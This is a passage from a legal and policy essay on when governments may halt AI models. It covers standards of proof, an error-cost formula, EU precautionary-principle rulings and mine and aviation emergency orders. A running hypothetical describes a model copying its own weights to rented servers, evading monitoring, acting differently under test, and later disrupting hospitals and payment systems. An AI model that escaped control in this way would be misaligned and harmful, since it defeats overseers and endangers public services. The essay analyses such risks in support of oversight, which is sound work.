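A bright line will cover some harmless events. A student's weak model that copied itself to a stranger's laptop would meet the sample definition. Limiting the law to frontier models would exclude the student's model, but it would probably also exclude the small models that worry Anthropic. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 30 billion weights would therefore need about 560 trillion tokens to reach California's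 threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far more than developers are known to use. It would be better to keep the definition broad, let officials decline to act, and require any order to be proportionate to the danger.

Companies might also try to game the rule by no longer looking for escape attempts, since recording one would expose them to a halt order. Mandatory logging would help, as would a heavier penalty for disabling monitoring than for reporting an attempt. An AI system that causes the same danger through behaviour the statute does not mention is harder to deal with. Officials would still need a general power based on risk to halt such a system.

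A list of forbidden behaviours can also become outdated. Palisade notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track. By September 2026 the organisers of the Global Call were urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). A legislature could let ministers update the list, subject to its approval, as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act does for its list of harms. A rule against copying without permission should at least last longer than one based on a RepliBench pass mark, which would need revising as models improved.

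The objections are weakest against a short first order. If a model has copied itself without permission, a few days' suspension is a reasonable precaution even if the copy later proves harmless. To extend the order, the government should have to show that the model still poses a serious risk.

### The replication case under the sample definition

In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. Under the sample definition, the official still needs enough evidence that the model sent the weights, but she does not have to show that harm is likely. If the logs credibly show a transfer by the model, she could treat it as an attempt, suspend the original for 72 hours and secure the logs, even if nobody knows whether the copy is running. If a person stole the weights, she would need the separate trigger for theft.

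In stage two, investigators have confirmed that the copy exists. If they can also show that the model made it, the case meets the definition before the copy does any damage. The official could then order the hosting company to disconnect the copy, if the statute covers hosting companies as well as developers.

By stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. The damage does not affect whether the trigger is met, but it can justify broader measures, such as disconnecting a whole group of servers. If the copy has spread to thousands of household devices, the official may have clear authority to stop it but no company that can carry out the order.

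## Standards of proof, from suspicion to clear evidence

An official who wants to halt a model for copying itself must first show that it did, and the statute's standard of proof determines how sure she must be. Judges developed the usual standards in cases about crime, child protection and mental illness. A legislature giving officials the power to halt AI systems would probably borrow from these standards, although not all of them suit decisions about future danger.

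### The five main standards

Reasonable suspicion is the weakest standard. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which a Cleveland detective suspected two men of planning a robbery, frisked them and found revolvers. The Court allowed the frisk on less evidence than an arrest requires. Police must point to specific facts and explain what they infer from them, so a hunch is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) gives the example of an officer who stopped two airport travellers because they had similar bags and kept glancing at each other. They were carrying cocaine, but the Supreme Court held that the officer's reasons for the stop were insufficient.

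Probable cause is the American standard for an arrest or a search warrant. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court equated it with a reasonable ground for believing someone guilty, which is close to the British "reasonable grounds to believe". Guilt need not be more likely than innocence. Police had found cocaine in a car and arrested all three occupants, and the Court held that they had probable cause. If only one of the three had owned the drugs and nothing showed which, each would have had a one in three chance of being the owner.

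Under the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, a fact is proved if it is more likely than not. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about taking children into care, the House of Lords rejected some British judges' suggestion that serious allegations need stronger proof. Baroness Hale wrote that the standard is the "simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", as Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reports.

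An unlikely event takes better evidence to prove than a likely one. In the House of Lords case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), Lord Hoffmann said it takes more to persuade someone that an animal in Regent's Park was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. Similarly, an official needs better evidence that a model copied itself than that an engineer left a backup on the wrong server, as long as self-copying remains rarer.

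Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required it before a state could confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington accepted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. The Court thought the balance of probabilities created too great a risk of wrongful confinement. It also rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt because psychiatrists can rarely be that certain and because doctors and relatives would have further chances to correct a mistake. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a critique of the ruling, argues that such a serious loss of liberty should require the criminal standard.

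British civil courts have no such intermediate standard. Hoffmann wrote in *Rehman* that the criminal standard is the only one higher than the balance of probabilities. A British bill that required "clear evidence" for a halt order would therefore need to define the phrase.

Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal convictions. The US Supreme Court extended it in *In re Winship* (1970) to children accused of acts that would be crimes if adults committed them. A halt order does not punish anyone, so this standard would matter mainly if prosecutors charged a company with disobeying one.

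### The percentages judges give

Courts usually avoid putting numbers on these phrases, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Pringle* that probable cause cannot be reduced to percentages. But researchers have asked judges for numbers. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. It compares some of these answers with those McCauliff obtained from federal judges in a 1982 study.

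| Standard | Average, 1982 study | Average, 2007–2012 | Standard deviation, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30.9% | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45.5% | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
| Balance of probabilities | 56.0% | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Not compared | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

The judges' answers for reasonable suspicion varied so widely that 20 and 64 per cent would both have been within one standard deviation of the average. Judges agreed much more closely about the standards they use for final verdicts.

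Emergency powers tend to use the lower standards, which judges disagree about most. Two judges could therefore apply the same legal wording to the same logs and reach opposite conclusions about a halt order. The judges surveyed also put probable cause almost as high as the balance of probabilities, although it is legally a lower standard. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample was not random and judges may answer a questionnaire differently from how they decide a case.

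An American court relied on such numbers in 2004, when the appeals court for the District of Columbia overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only evidence came from a victim who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority cited a survey by Simon and Mahan (1971), *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, in which about a third of judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 80 per cent and the rest put it higher. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

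### Why a future danger cannot be proved

*Rehman* is the leading British case on how sure a minister must be when making decisions to protect national security. Unlike a court deciding whether a robbery probably happened, she often has to decide about something that hasn't happened yet.

Shafiq Ur Rehman was a Pakistani minister of religion working in Oldham. In 1998 the Home Secretary decided to deport him, saying that he was involved with an Islamist terrorist organisation. Rehman appealed to a special tribunal, which required proof to a "high civil balance of probabilities". It considered the four main allegations separately, found none of them proved and allowed his appeal.

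The House of Lords unanimously held that the tribunal had asked the wrong question. Lord Hoffmann wrote that a standard of proof makes sense for deciding whether an event happened, but is "not particularly helpful" for judging the extent of a future risk. Lord Slynn thought the government should prove, to the ordinary civil standard, any specific past acts it relied on. Beyond that, the Home Secretary needed only material from which he could reasonably conclude that there was a "real possibility" of harm to national security.

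The minister's opinion still needs a factual basis, and a tribunal can reject a view that no reasonable minister could hold. Otherwise Hoffmann wanted judges to allow ministers considerable room in assessing risk, because ministers have better advice and answer to voters. A government defending a halt order in Britain would cite this reasoning. The company could reply that Rehman was a foreign national subject to immigration control, which Lord Steyn treated as important. It could also argue that courts should apply closer scrutiny under a statute requiring "reasonable grounds to believe" than they did under the deportation power.

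British family courts use a similar approach when deciding whether to protect a child. The UK Supreme Court's *Re S-B (Children)* (2009) explains that the facts behind a forecast must be more likely true than not, but the feared harm need only be a real possibility. The more serious the harm, the less likely it needs to be, so a court may act at once on a smaller chance of a parent killing a child than of the child missing school.

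The two cases differ on how to treat several doubtful past events. Under *Re S-B*, a mere possibility that something happened cannot support a forecast. In *Rehman*, the judges accepted that allegations could together show a danger even if the government could not prove any one of them to a high degree of probability.

Adding up evidence in this way can be sound. Suppose four log entries each have a 40 per cent chance of recording an unauthorised transfer of a model's weights, so each one alone is probably a false alarm. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. If the same faulty program wrote all four, they are not independent, and the chance may be barely above 40 per cent. An official with several weak clues therefore has to find out whether they share a source.

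### The error-cost rule

Hoffmann wrote that the Home Secretary, when deciding whether to deport someone, must take into account the probability of harm, the importance of the security interest, and the consequences for that person. A simple formula can combine the same three factors for a halt order.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous in the way the official fears. Let *C* be the cost of a needless halt, and *L* the loss from failing to halt a dangerous model, after subtracting what the halt itself would have cost. If she halts the model, she has made a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If she leaves it running, the expected cost of error is *p* × *L*. Halting is better when:

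*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*. She should therefore act when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The rule fits the ordinary legal standards reasonably well. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the civil standard. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the parties to an ordinary lawsuit share the risk of error roughly equally. A threshold of 90 per cent, the judges' average for reasonable doubt, implies that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

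Suppose that a dangerous model would cause a £500 million loss and that any of three measures would prevent it. The costs are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Cost if needless (*C*) | Calculation, in £ million | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the service for one hour | £1 million | 1 / 501 | 0.2% |
| Suspend it for a week | £100 million | 100 / 600 | 17% |
| Withdraw it permanently | £5 billion | 5,000 / 5,500 | 91% |

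Harsher measures need more proof because imposing them by mistake costs more. But in practice the three measures would prevent different amounts of loss. If slowing the service for an hour would avoid only £4 million of damage, the threshold for doing it rises from 0.2 to 20 per cent. Thin evidence can justify a mild measure only if the measure does some good, even if that is only giving engineers time to examine the logs.

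Permanent withdrawal should also have to be better than the next milder option. Suppose a week's suspension, renewable if the danger continues, would already prevent £400 million of the loss. Withdrawal would then prevent only another £100 million, while a mistaken withdrawal would cost £4.9 billion more than a mistaken suspension. The threshold for choosing withdrawal over suspension is therefore 4,900 / 5,000, or 98 per cent.

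### When the loss is unknown or irreversible

The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of *L*. For the week's suspension, the threshold is 67 per cent if the estimated loss is £50 million and 1 per cent if it is £10 billion. Experts on AI could easily disagree by that much. An official could then justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable estimate, while appearing to have calculated the answer.

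Irreversible catastrophes make this problem worse. If an official values the loss at £5 trillion, the formula would justify permanent withdrawal at a probability of 0.1 per cent. If she treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero is enough. She could then ban a model because of a story that nobody can disprove. A halt can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies because a hospital loses an AI service, or if officials destroy the only copy of a model's weights.

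The best safeguard is to require that a forecast rest on some proved facts, as *Re S-B* does. An official could not then halt a model merely because it might escape, however terrible the result would be. She would need evidence about that model, such as a confirmed transfer of weights or a test in which it disabled its monitoring. EU courts have developed their own rules on acting before a risk is proved.

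A grave but uncertain danger also justifies acting early more than it justifies acting harshly. An official can suspend a service for two days and restore it on the third, when she has better evidence. If she waits for that evidence before acting, she may be too late to prevent the harm.

### A graduated scheme

The Congressional Research Service explains that American criminal law requires less proof for lesser intrusions, so police need more evidence to arrest someone than to frisk them. A halt statute could do the same. It should apply its standard of proof to what has happened and state separately how serious the future risk must be.

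| What the official may order | What she must show about past or present facts | What she must conclude about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over information and preserve logs | Reasonable suspicion of a specified event, such as unauthorised copying | Nothing further |
| Suspend the model for up to a week | Reasonable grounds to believe that the event happened | A real possibility of serious harm that the suspension would reduce |
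| Extend the suspension | The event probably happened | A continuing serious risk that outweighs the cost of the suspension |
| Withdraw the model permanently | Clear evidence of the event and of a defect the developer cannot repair | A serious risk that no milder measure would control |

The first step, demanding logs, needs little proof because a needless demand takes up some of a developer's staff time and perhaps reveals some confidential information. This step also solves the British minister's difficulty in getting the logs under the Civil Contingencies Act.

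The statute could also let officials slow a service for an hour on reasonable suspicion, if doing so would not endanger anyone who relies on it.

*Addington* supports requiring "clear evidence" for permanent withdrawal. Nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt what a model will do, any more than they can for a psychiatric patient, so requiring such proof would make the power to withdraw models useless. But the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on continuing review to correct mistakes. The developer of a permanently withdrawn model should therefore be able to apply for its return if new tests show it is safe.

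The scheme would also specify how strong the evidence must be to recall a general-purpose model, which the European AI Act's test for recall does not do.

### Officials may stretch a low standard

One objection is that officials will treat "reasonable grounds" as permission to act whenever they feel worried. In the airport case, an officer did something similar with reasonable suspicion. Officials may also fear blame for a missed catastrophe much more than criticism for a needless suspension, so they may overestimate the harm from a catastrophe and underestimate the harm from a suspension. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how much a government can do under the undefined term "unacceptable risk".

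Repeated short orders are a particular danger because a government could suspend a model one week at a time for a year, withdrawing it in practice without ever producing clear evidence. The scheme partly prevents this by requiring more proof for an extension. The statute should also forbid a second order based on the same evidence, so that officials cannot restart the week by issuing a new order.

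Requiring an official to write down the specific facts before she signs an order, or within hours in an extreme emergency, would also help a judge check later whether she had more than a hunch. Compensation for unreasonable orders would make the government bear some of their cost, though the prospect of a very large bill might also discourage justified orders.

Some of the government's evidence may be secret. In Rehman's case, the government could give part of its evidence to the tribunal in private, while a special advocate represented him at hearings he could not attend. A tribunal for AI companies could use the same arrangement. This would be better than what happened in June 2026, when, according to Anthropic, the government gave the company only verbal evidence. However, a developer that cannot see the technical evidence may struggle to give an innocent explanation for it.

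### Shifting the burden to the developer

A different objection is that the standard may still be too high, because the developer usually has the best evidence. A company could defeat an order by keeping poor logs or handing them over slowly.

A legislature could respond by shifting the burden of proof from the government to the developer. The burden determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient. Suppose experts are evenly divided on whether a model transferred its own weights. On the balance of probabilities, whichever side has the burden loses, because 50 per cent is not more likely than not. Shifting the burden therefore gives the developer a strong reason to keep good records and produce them quickly.

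The law should not shift the burden of proof to the developer on every question. It can reasonably require a developer to explain where its weights went, who authorised a transfer and whether monitoring was working. But a developer can't prove that a model will never cause serious harm, and requiring that proof would let the government ban any model. The scientists who agreed the Beijing red lines wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross them. That is workable if developers have to pass specified tests, but not if they have to prove that no test could ever reveal a danger.

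Before the burden shifts to the developer, the government should also have to show reasonable grounds to believe that an unauthorised transfer occurred. The burden should shift only for facts within the developer's control. If an AI system deleted the logs, the developer may be unable to answer through no fault of its own. Extending a suspension could still be justified, because a suspension is meant to contain risk, but missing logs alone should not count as clear evidence for permanent withdrawal.

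### The replication case under the graduated scheme

In stage one, the logs contain signs that a model copied its weights to rented servers, but experts disagree about whether it did. Specific log entries are enough for reasonable suspicion, so the official can immediately secure the developer's and the hosting company's records.

In the first section's example, the 60 per cent chance that a copy exists gives her reasonable grounds to believe that the copying happened. But the chance of serious harm within the week is only 12 per cent, below the 17 per cent threshold for suspending the developer's service for a week, and suspending it would not stop the copy anyway. Disconnecting the suspect servers would stop it, and if doing so needlessly would cost £1 million, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. An order to the hosting company therefore needs much weaker evidence than an order to the developer.

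By stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy and the chance of serious harm rises to 20 per cent, which makes the order to the hosting company even easier to justify. The main dispute is now whether the model or a thief made the copy, which affects whether the original might escape again. *Re S-B* gives the example of a child whom one of two people has certainly assaulted, where it makes no sense to start by assuming that neither is likely to have done it. Likewise, the weights have certainly moved, so the official should compare the two explanations rather than dismiss self-copying because it is rare. If the developer cannot account for the transfer, the shifted burden would help the official extend a suspension of the original. Permanent withdrawal would require clear evidence that the developer could not prevent another escape.

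In stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. The official could have the hosting companies disconnect it at once and delete it after investigators have preserved the evidence. Deletion is permanent, so she needs clear evidence that she has identified the escaped copy and not another customer's model. She does not need to show that the original is beyond repair, because the developer loses almost nothing when an unauthorised copy is destroyed.

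## EU court rulings on acting before a risk is proved

Under the precautionary principle, an EU authority may act against a danger to health, safety or the environment before scientists have proved the danger exists. The authority needs some scientific evidence, and it must keep its measure proportionate and reconsider it as knowledge improves. EU judges worked out these conditions in cases about beef, animal feed, maize and pesticides. None of the leading cases concerns AI, but an official who suspects a model is dangerous would also have to decide what to do while experts disagree.

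The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only for environmental policy and do not define it. EU food law defines it in a provision that the Court of Justice quoted in *Fidenato and Others* (2017). Authorities may adopt "provisional risk management measures" when an assessment has identified possible harm to health but "scientific uncertainty persists". They must review the measures within a reasonable time.

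Two courts in Luxembourg decide these cases. Companies usually begin in the General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance until 2009. The Court of Justice hears appeals and answers questions from national courts.

### The ban on British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle in 1986. On 20 March 1996 scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. They called a link with BSE the "most likely explanation" but had no direct evidence of one. Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passes to humans. On 27 March the Commission banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and cattle products to any country.

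Britain challenged the ban before the Court of Justice in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998). It argued that BSE was an old problem, that its existing safeguards worked, and that the Commission really wanted to calm consumers and protect the beef market. The Court rejected these arguments. It held that the scientists' announcement had turned a theoretical link into a possible one, and that authorities need not wait until the "reality and seriousness" of a risk are fully apparent. It reached the same conclusion that day in a companion case begun by British farmers.

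Britain had no adequate system for tagging and tracking cattle, so nobody could be certain that a particular calf's mother was free of BSE. Inspectors making unannounced visits had also found that many slaughterhouses were breaking the safety rules. The Court counted both facts in the Commission's favour. By analogy, a developer's poor logs or neglected safeguards could help to justify a halt order.

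The Court also relied on the ban being temporary. Britain had to report to the Commission every two weeks, and the Commission lifted the ban on bull semen after its scientists had given an opinion. The judges asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", a deferential standard of review. They refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, and ruled more than two years after the ban began.

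The Court judged the Commission's decision on the evidence available in March 1996, so the Commission won without confirmation that BSE causes the human disease. Scientists confirmed the link later.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) gives the fullest account of the principle. Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and that this resistance would spread to bacteria in people. Related antibiotics used in human medicine might then stop working.

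For the feared harm to occur, resistance had to develop in the animals, reach people through food or contact, pass to bacteria that cause human disease, and make a treatment fail. The evidence was good for the first step but much weaker for the later ones. Denmark banned virginiamycin anyway in January 1998 and sent its evidence to the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition. The committee found the evidence insufficient and did not recommend a ban. A newer Danish experiment on live rats then suggested that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut, though it did not show that this happened in people.

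In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed. Pfizer argued that the Council had demanded "zero risk" and put politics ahead of science, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

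The Court of First Instance upheld the ban without requiring conclusive evidence. But it held that an authority cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case. There must be some probability of harm, adequately supported by the data available at the time, so an authority cannot ban a product merely because nobody can prove it safe.

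An authority must also obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows, from advisers who are expert, independent and open about their work. It must normally consult the relevant scientific committee, even if no statute requires this. The Court of First Instance made an exception in the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). It accepted a ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without a committee opinion on that product, where the Council already had research on its class of antibiotics.

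Scientific advice does not bind the authority, because politicians, not scientists, answer for the decision. But if the authority departs from the advice, it must examine the committee's reasoning carefully and impartially, and give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice. The Council met this standard in *Pfizer*, partly because it could accept some of the committee's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. The judges checked whether the Council had a sound scientific basis for its decision, without deciding which scientists were right.

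Pfizer had also asked for the ban to be suspended during the case. In 1999 the court's president refused, reasoning that increased resistance in human medicine could not be "ruled out" and that its consequences would be very serious, according to a Court of Justice press release. That standard was easier to meet than the test in the final judgment three years later. So a developer could quickly lose a request to restart its model and still win the case years later.

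### When a statute sets its own test

Some statutes specify when an authority may take emergency measures. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), Italy had suspended the sale of foods made from four types of genetically modified maize. The companies had used a simplified procedure for foods "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. According to *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a British scientific committee had found the products equivalent to ordinary maize and "safe for use in food". Italian scientists had found traces of modified proteins in them but no danger to health.

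The law let a country suspend such a food if it had "detailed grounds" for considering that the food endangered health or the environment. The Court of Justice held that judges should interpret this test in the light of the precautionary principle. Italy could therefore act without a complete risk assessment if the data were insufficient to produce one, but it needed specific evidence of danger, not just general unease about the simplified procedure. The Court left the Italian judges to apply the test.

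*Fidenato* set a firmer limit. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for emergency measures against MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised in 1998. The Commission saw no urgent need, but Italy banned the crop that July. In September the European Food Safety Authority found no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two others with growing the maize, and the defendants argued that the ban was unlawful.

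The Court of Justice held that Italy could act, and even renew its ban, until the EU made its own decision. But the statute required it to be "evident" that the product was likely to cause a "serious" risk. To meet that test, Italy needed new evidence, based on reliable scientific data, of a significant risk that clearly jeopardised health or the environment. It could not use the precautionary principle to relax the test.

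The Court explained that the statute covered products that had already passed a safety assessment, whereas the general principle also covers food that nobody has assessed. In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance had protected authorised medicines in a similar way. Under the judgment, available from Lexploria, the Commission can withdraw an authorisation only if it establishes one of the statutory grounds for doing so. A new criterion for judging a drug's effectiveness did not justify withdrawal without new data or a new potential risk.

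### Bayer and the pesticides that may harm bees

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the danger to bees. Farmers could no longer use them on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals but could still use them on sugar beet. Bayer and Syngenta sued that August (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*) and lost in the General Court in 2018.

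Bayer lost its appeal to the Court of Justice in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). The Court held that an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required when the science is uncertain. The authority may impose restrictions when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, provided real harm remains likely if the risk materialises. Bayer complained that the judgment gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on "the slightest evidence", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021).

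That complaint is exaggerated. On the same day in 2018 that it ruled against Bayer, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it. The Commission has wide freedom in judging uncertain evidence, but it must still assess the consequences of its measures.

It is harder to make the Commission act when it does not want to. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines the precautionary principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat. But more recently the General Court dismissed a campaign group's claim that renewing the approval of the insecticide cypermethrin breached the principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024).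 A campaign group would probably find it difficult to get a court to force the Commission to halt an AI model.

### A working test

Taken together, the judgments support a test with five elements:

1. The authority identifies a specific hazard and explains how it could cause harm.
2. Qualified and independent experts assess it, using the best evidence available in the time.
3. Uncertainty remains, but the evidence makes the risk more than conjecture.
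4. The authority adopts a provisional measure that is suitable, no harsher than necessary and in proportion to its aim.
5. The authority reviews the measure as knowledge grows.

Under the third element, an official applying *Pfizer* would have to show evidence of a real risk before weighing the costs of halting and of waiting, a safeguard that the error-cost rule lacks.

The last two elements protect companies less than they seem to. The ban on British beef exports began to ease in 1999 and did not end completely until 2006. The antibiotics never returned to animal feed, and the EU banned all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so a provisional measure lasting two years could end a model's commercial life. For AI, "provisional" should mean days or weeks, with a fixed date for the first review.

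### Capability tests as a risk assessment

In *Pfizer*, the judges described a scientific risk assessment as having four steps. The table shows how each step applies to the antibiotic and to a model that might copy itself.

| Step | Virginiamycin | A model that might copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Resistant bacteria could make human medicines fail | Uncontrolled copies could disrupt essential services |
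| Characterise the hazard | How readily resistance spreads and how serious a failed treatment would be | How reliably the model copies itself and what a copy can do |
| Assess exposure | How much resistance reaches people through food or contact | Which servers, money and passwords the model can reach, and how well others protect their computers |
| Characterise the risk | The likelihood and severity of harm to patients | The likelihood and severity of harm to people and services |

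Capability tests mainly help with the first two steps. Palisade's replication experiments, like the rat experiment, are evidence that something can happen under laboratory conditions. An official would also need evidence about exposure, such as the permissions a developer has given its model and the defences of the hospitals the model might attack.

Judges accept inconclusive studies as a basis for precaution, so calling the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", as Uuk and colleagues did, does not make the risk purely hypothetical. Their review would be a better defence for a developer whose own model had never shown any sign of being able to replicate autonomously.

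Independence may be a bigger difficulty. Developers run many of the tests on their own models, and a regulator that relied only on those results would struggle to show that its assessment was independent. The AI Office can reduce this problem by running its own evaluation or consulting its scientific panel. If the panel saw no serious danger, the Commission could still act, but it would have to answer the panel's reasoning in comparable technical detail.

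A capability test can also become misleading faster than a toxicology study. A developer may change a model's safeguards or give it new tools, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. An assessment should therefore state which version was tested, what tools it had and how hard the testers tried to bring out the dangerous behaviour. *Alpharma* suggests that results from one model could be used as evidence against a closely related model, such as one with the same weights and fewer safeguards, but they would be much weaker evidence about a competitor's model.

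### Whether the AI Act leaves room for precaution

The articles of the AI Act do not mention the precautionary principle, but that alone does not exclude it. In *Artegodan*, the Court of First Instance described it as a general principle of EU law that protects public health, safety and the environment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models also recognises the principle's role, particularly for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, but it gives the Commission no additional powers.

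The AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, fits the courts' approach. So does Article 93's test for mitigation, a "serious and substantiated concern", which allows for uncertainty but not conjecture. A developer might cite *Fidenato* to demand evidence of an evident danger. The Commission would have a good reply, because that case depended on different statutory wording and on a product the EU had already authorised. The AI Act, by contrast, does not require general-purpose models to pass an official safety assessment before sale.

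*Fidenato* would matter more if the Commission tried to use precaution to avoid an express condition. For example, the Commission could not rely on precaution instead of showing the prima facie infringement required for an interim measure. It also cannot use precaution to bring an unreleased model within the Act or to make an order addressed to a developer binding on a hosting company.

Ferri (2025) concludes from the case law that the precautionary principle could be key to action in the early phases of managing an emergency. This is plausible for AI if an authority already has a suitable power. The principle helps an official decide whether the evidence is good enough to use that power.

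### Risks on both sides

The best-known scholarly criticism is that acting can also be dangerous. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. A halt order could protect hospitals from a model that attacks computers, but it could also take away a model that engineers use to find security flaws, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did.

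The EU courts require evidence of a particular risk, a proportionate measure and, as the fipronil ruling shows, some attention to the consequences of acting, so they do not apply the precautionary principle in that strong form. A precaution can also be modest. The European Environment Agency notes that slaughtering almost the entire British herd in the early years of BSE might have cost £12–15 billion. A ban on eating visibly sick cattle would have reduced the risk for far less money.

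This reply answers Sunstein's logical objection but does not guarantee good decisions. Judges reviewing complex scientific measures look mainly for manifest errors, so an authority could weigh a measure's drawbacks badly and still win in court. A statute on halting AI could reduce that danger by requiring the official to compare the order with a milder one and record how each would affect people who rely on the model.

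### The replication case under the precautionary principle

In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. The hazard is specific, and the disputed logs and tests of the model's abilities would together be more than conjecture. In the first section's example, the chance of serious harm within a week is 12 per cent. EU judges have not set a numerical threshold, but an official could reasonably argue that a 12 per cent chance is a real risk.

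The developer could reply that the dispute is about a past event rather than uncertain science, so the government should prove the event. The BSE judgment helps the official because the Court accepted doubts that poor records had created about particular animals. British family courts, following *Re S-B*, would first require proof that the copying probably happened.

The measure still has to reduce the risk. The beef ban was suitable because 99.7 per cent of confirmed BSE cases were in Britain, so closing one border contained most of the danger. Suspending the developer's European service would not contain a copy on someone else's servers. If national law gives officials power over the hosting company, disconnecting the suspect servers for two days while engineers check the logs would fit the principle much better.

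In stage two, investigators have confirmed that the copy exists, but it has done no damage. The remaining uncertainty is about what it will do, and the judges accepted that kind of uncertainty in *Pfizer* and *Bayer*. Capability tests could therefore support keeping the copy offline, with a review as soon as investigators have examined it.

The original model needs its own assessment. Its escape would be new evidence that the developer's safeguards do not work, much as slaughterhouse inspections provided new evidence in the BSE case. That evidence could justify suspending the original until the developer fixes the safeguards, even if nobody knows whether the model would escape again. Once independent testers confirm the fix, the Commission would need new evidence of danger to keep the model offline.

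## Orders that stop mines, aircraft and reactors before a hearing

EU judges let authorities act before scientists have proved a danger. Some safety regulators can also issue summary orders before hearing from the company. American and British officials have used such orders for decades to clear mines, ground aircraft, suspend nuclear licences and stop dangerous work. These powers are much narrower than emergency legislation and could be a better model for a law on halting AI.

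### Clearing a mine

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (U.S. Code, *Mineral Lands and Mining*), an inspector who "finds that an imminent danger exists" must order the mine's operator to withdraw people from the affected area. The inspector does not have to show that the operator broke a rule. The order must describe the danger in detail, and it lasts until an inspector determines that the danger and its causes no longer exist.

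Section 3(j) of the Act defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before someone can correct it. Imminence therefore depends on how long the repair takes. A mine roof that will probably fall within a month is an imminent danger if it needs six weeks of work, but it may not be if a crew can secure it in an afternoon. This definition could also work well for AI. A flaw that attackers will probably exploit within a month would be an imminent danger if the developer needed two months to fix it.

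The Act does not specify how strong the inspector's evidence must be. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission to cancel the order. The commission must promptly offer a hearing, but neither it nor a court can suspend the order in the meantime.

The Act also has a slower procedure for a danger that is not yet imminent. It applies if existing technology cannot remove the danger and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining will not make it imminent. The government must then investigate and offer a public hearing before it orders people out. A legislature could copy this procedure for a model with a dangerous ability that its developer does not yet know how to control.

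### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an immediate order after determining that an emergency "related to safety in air commerce" requires immediate action. The FAA used this power on 13 March 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

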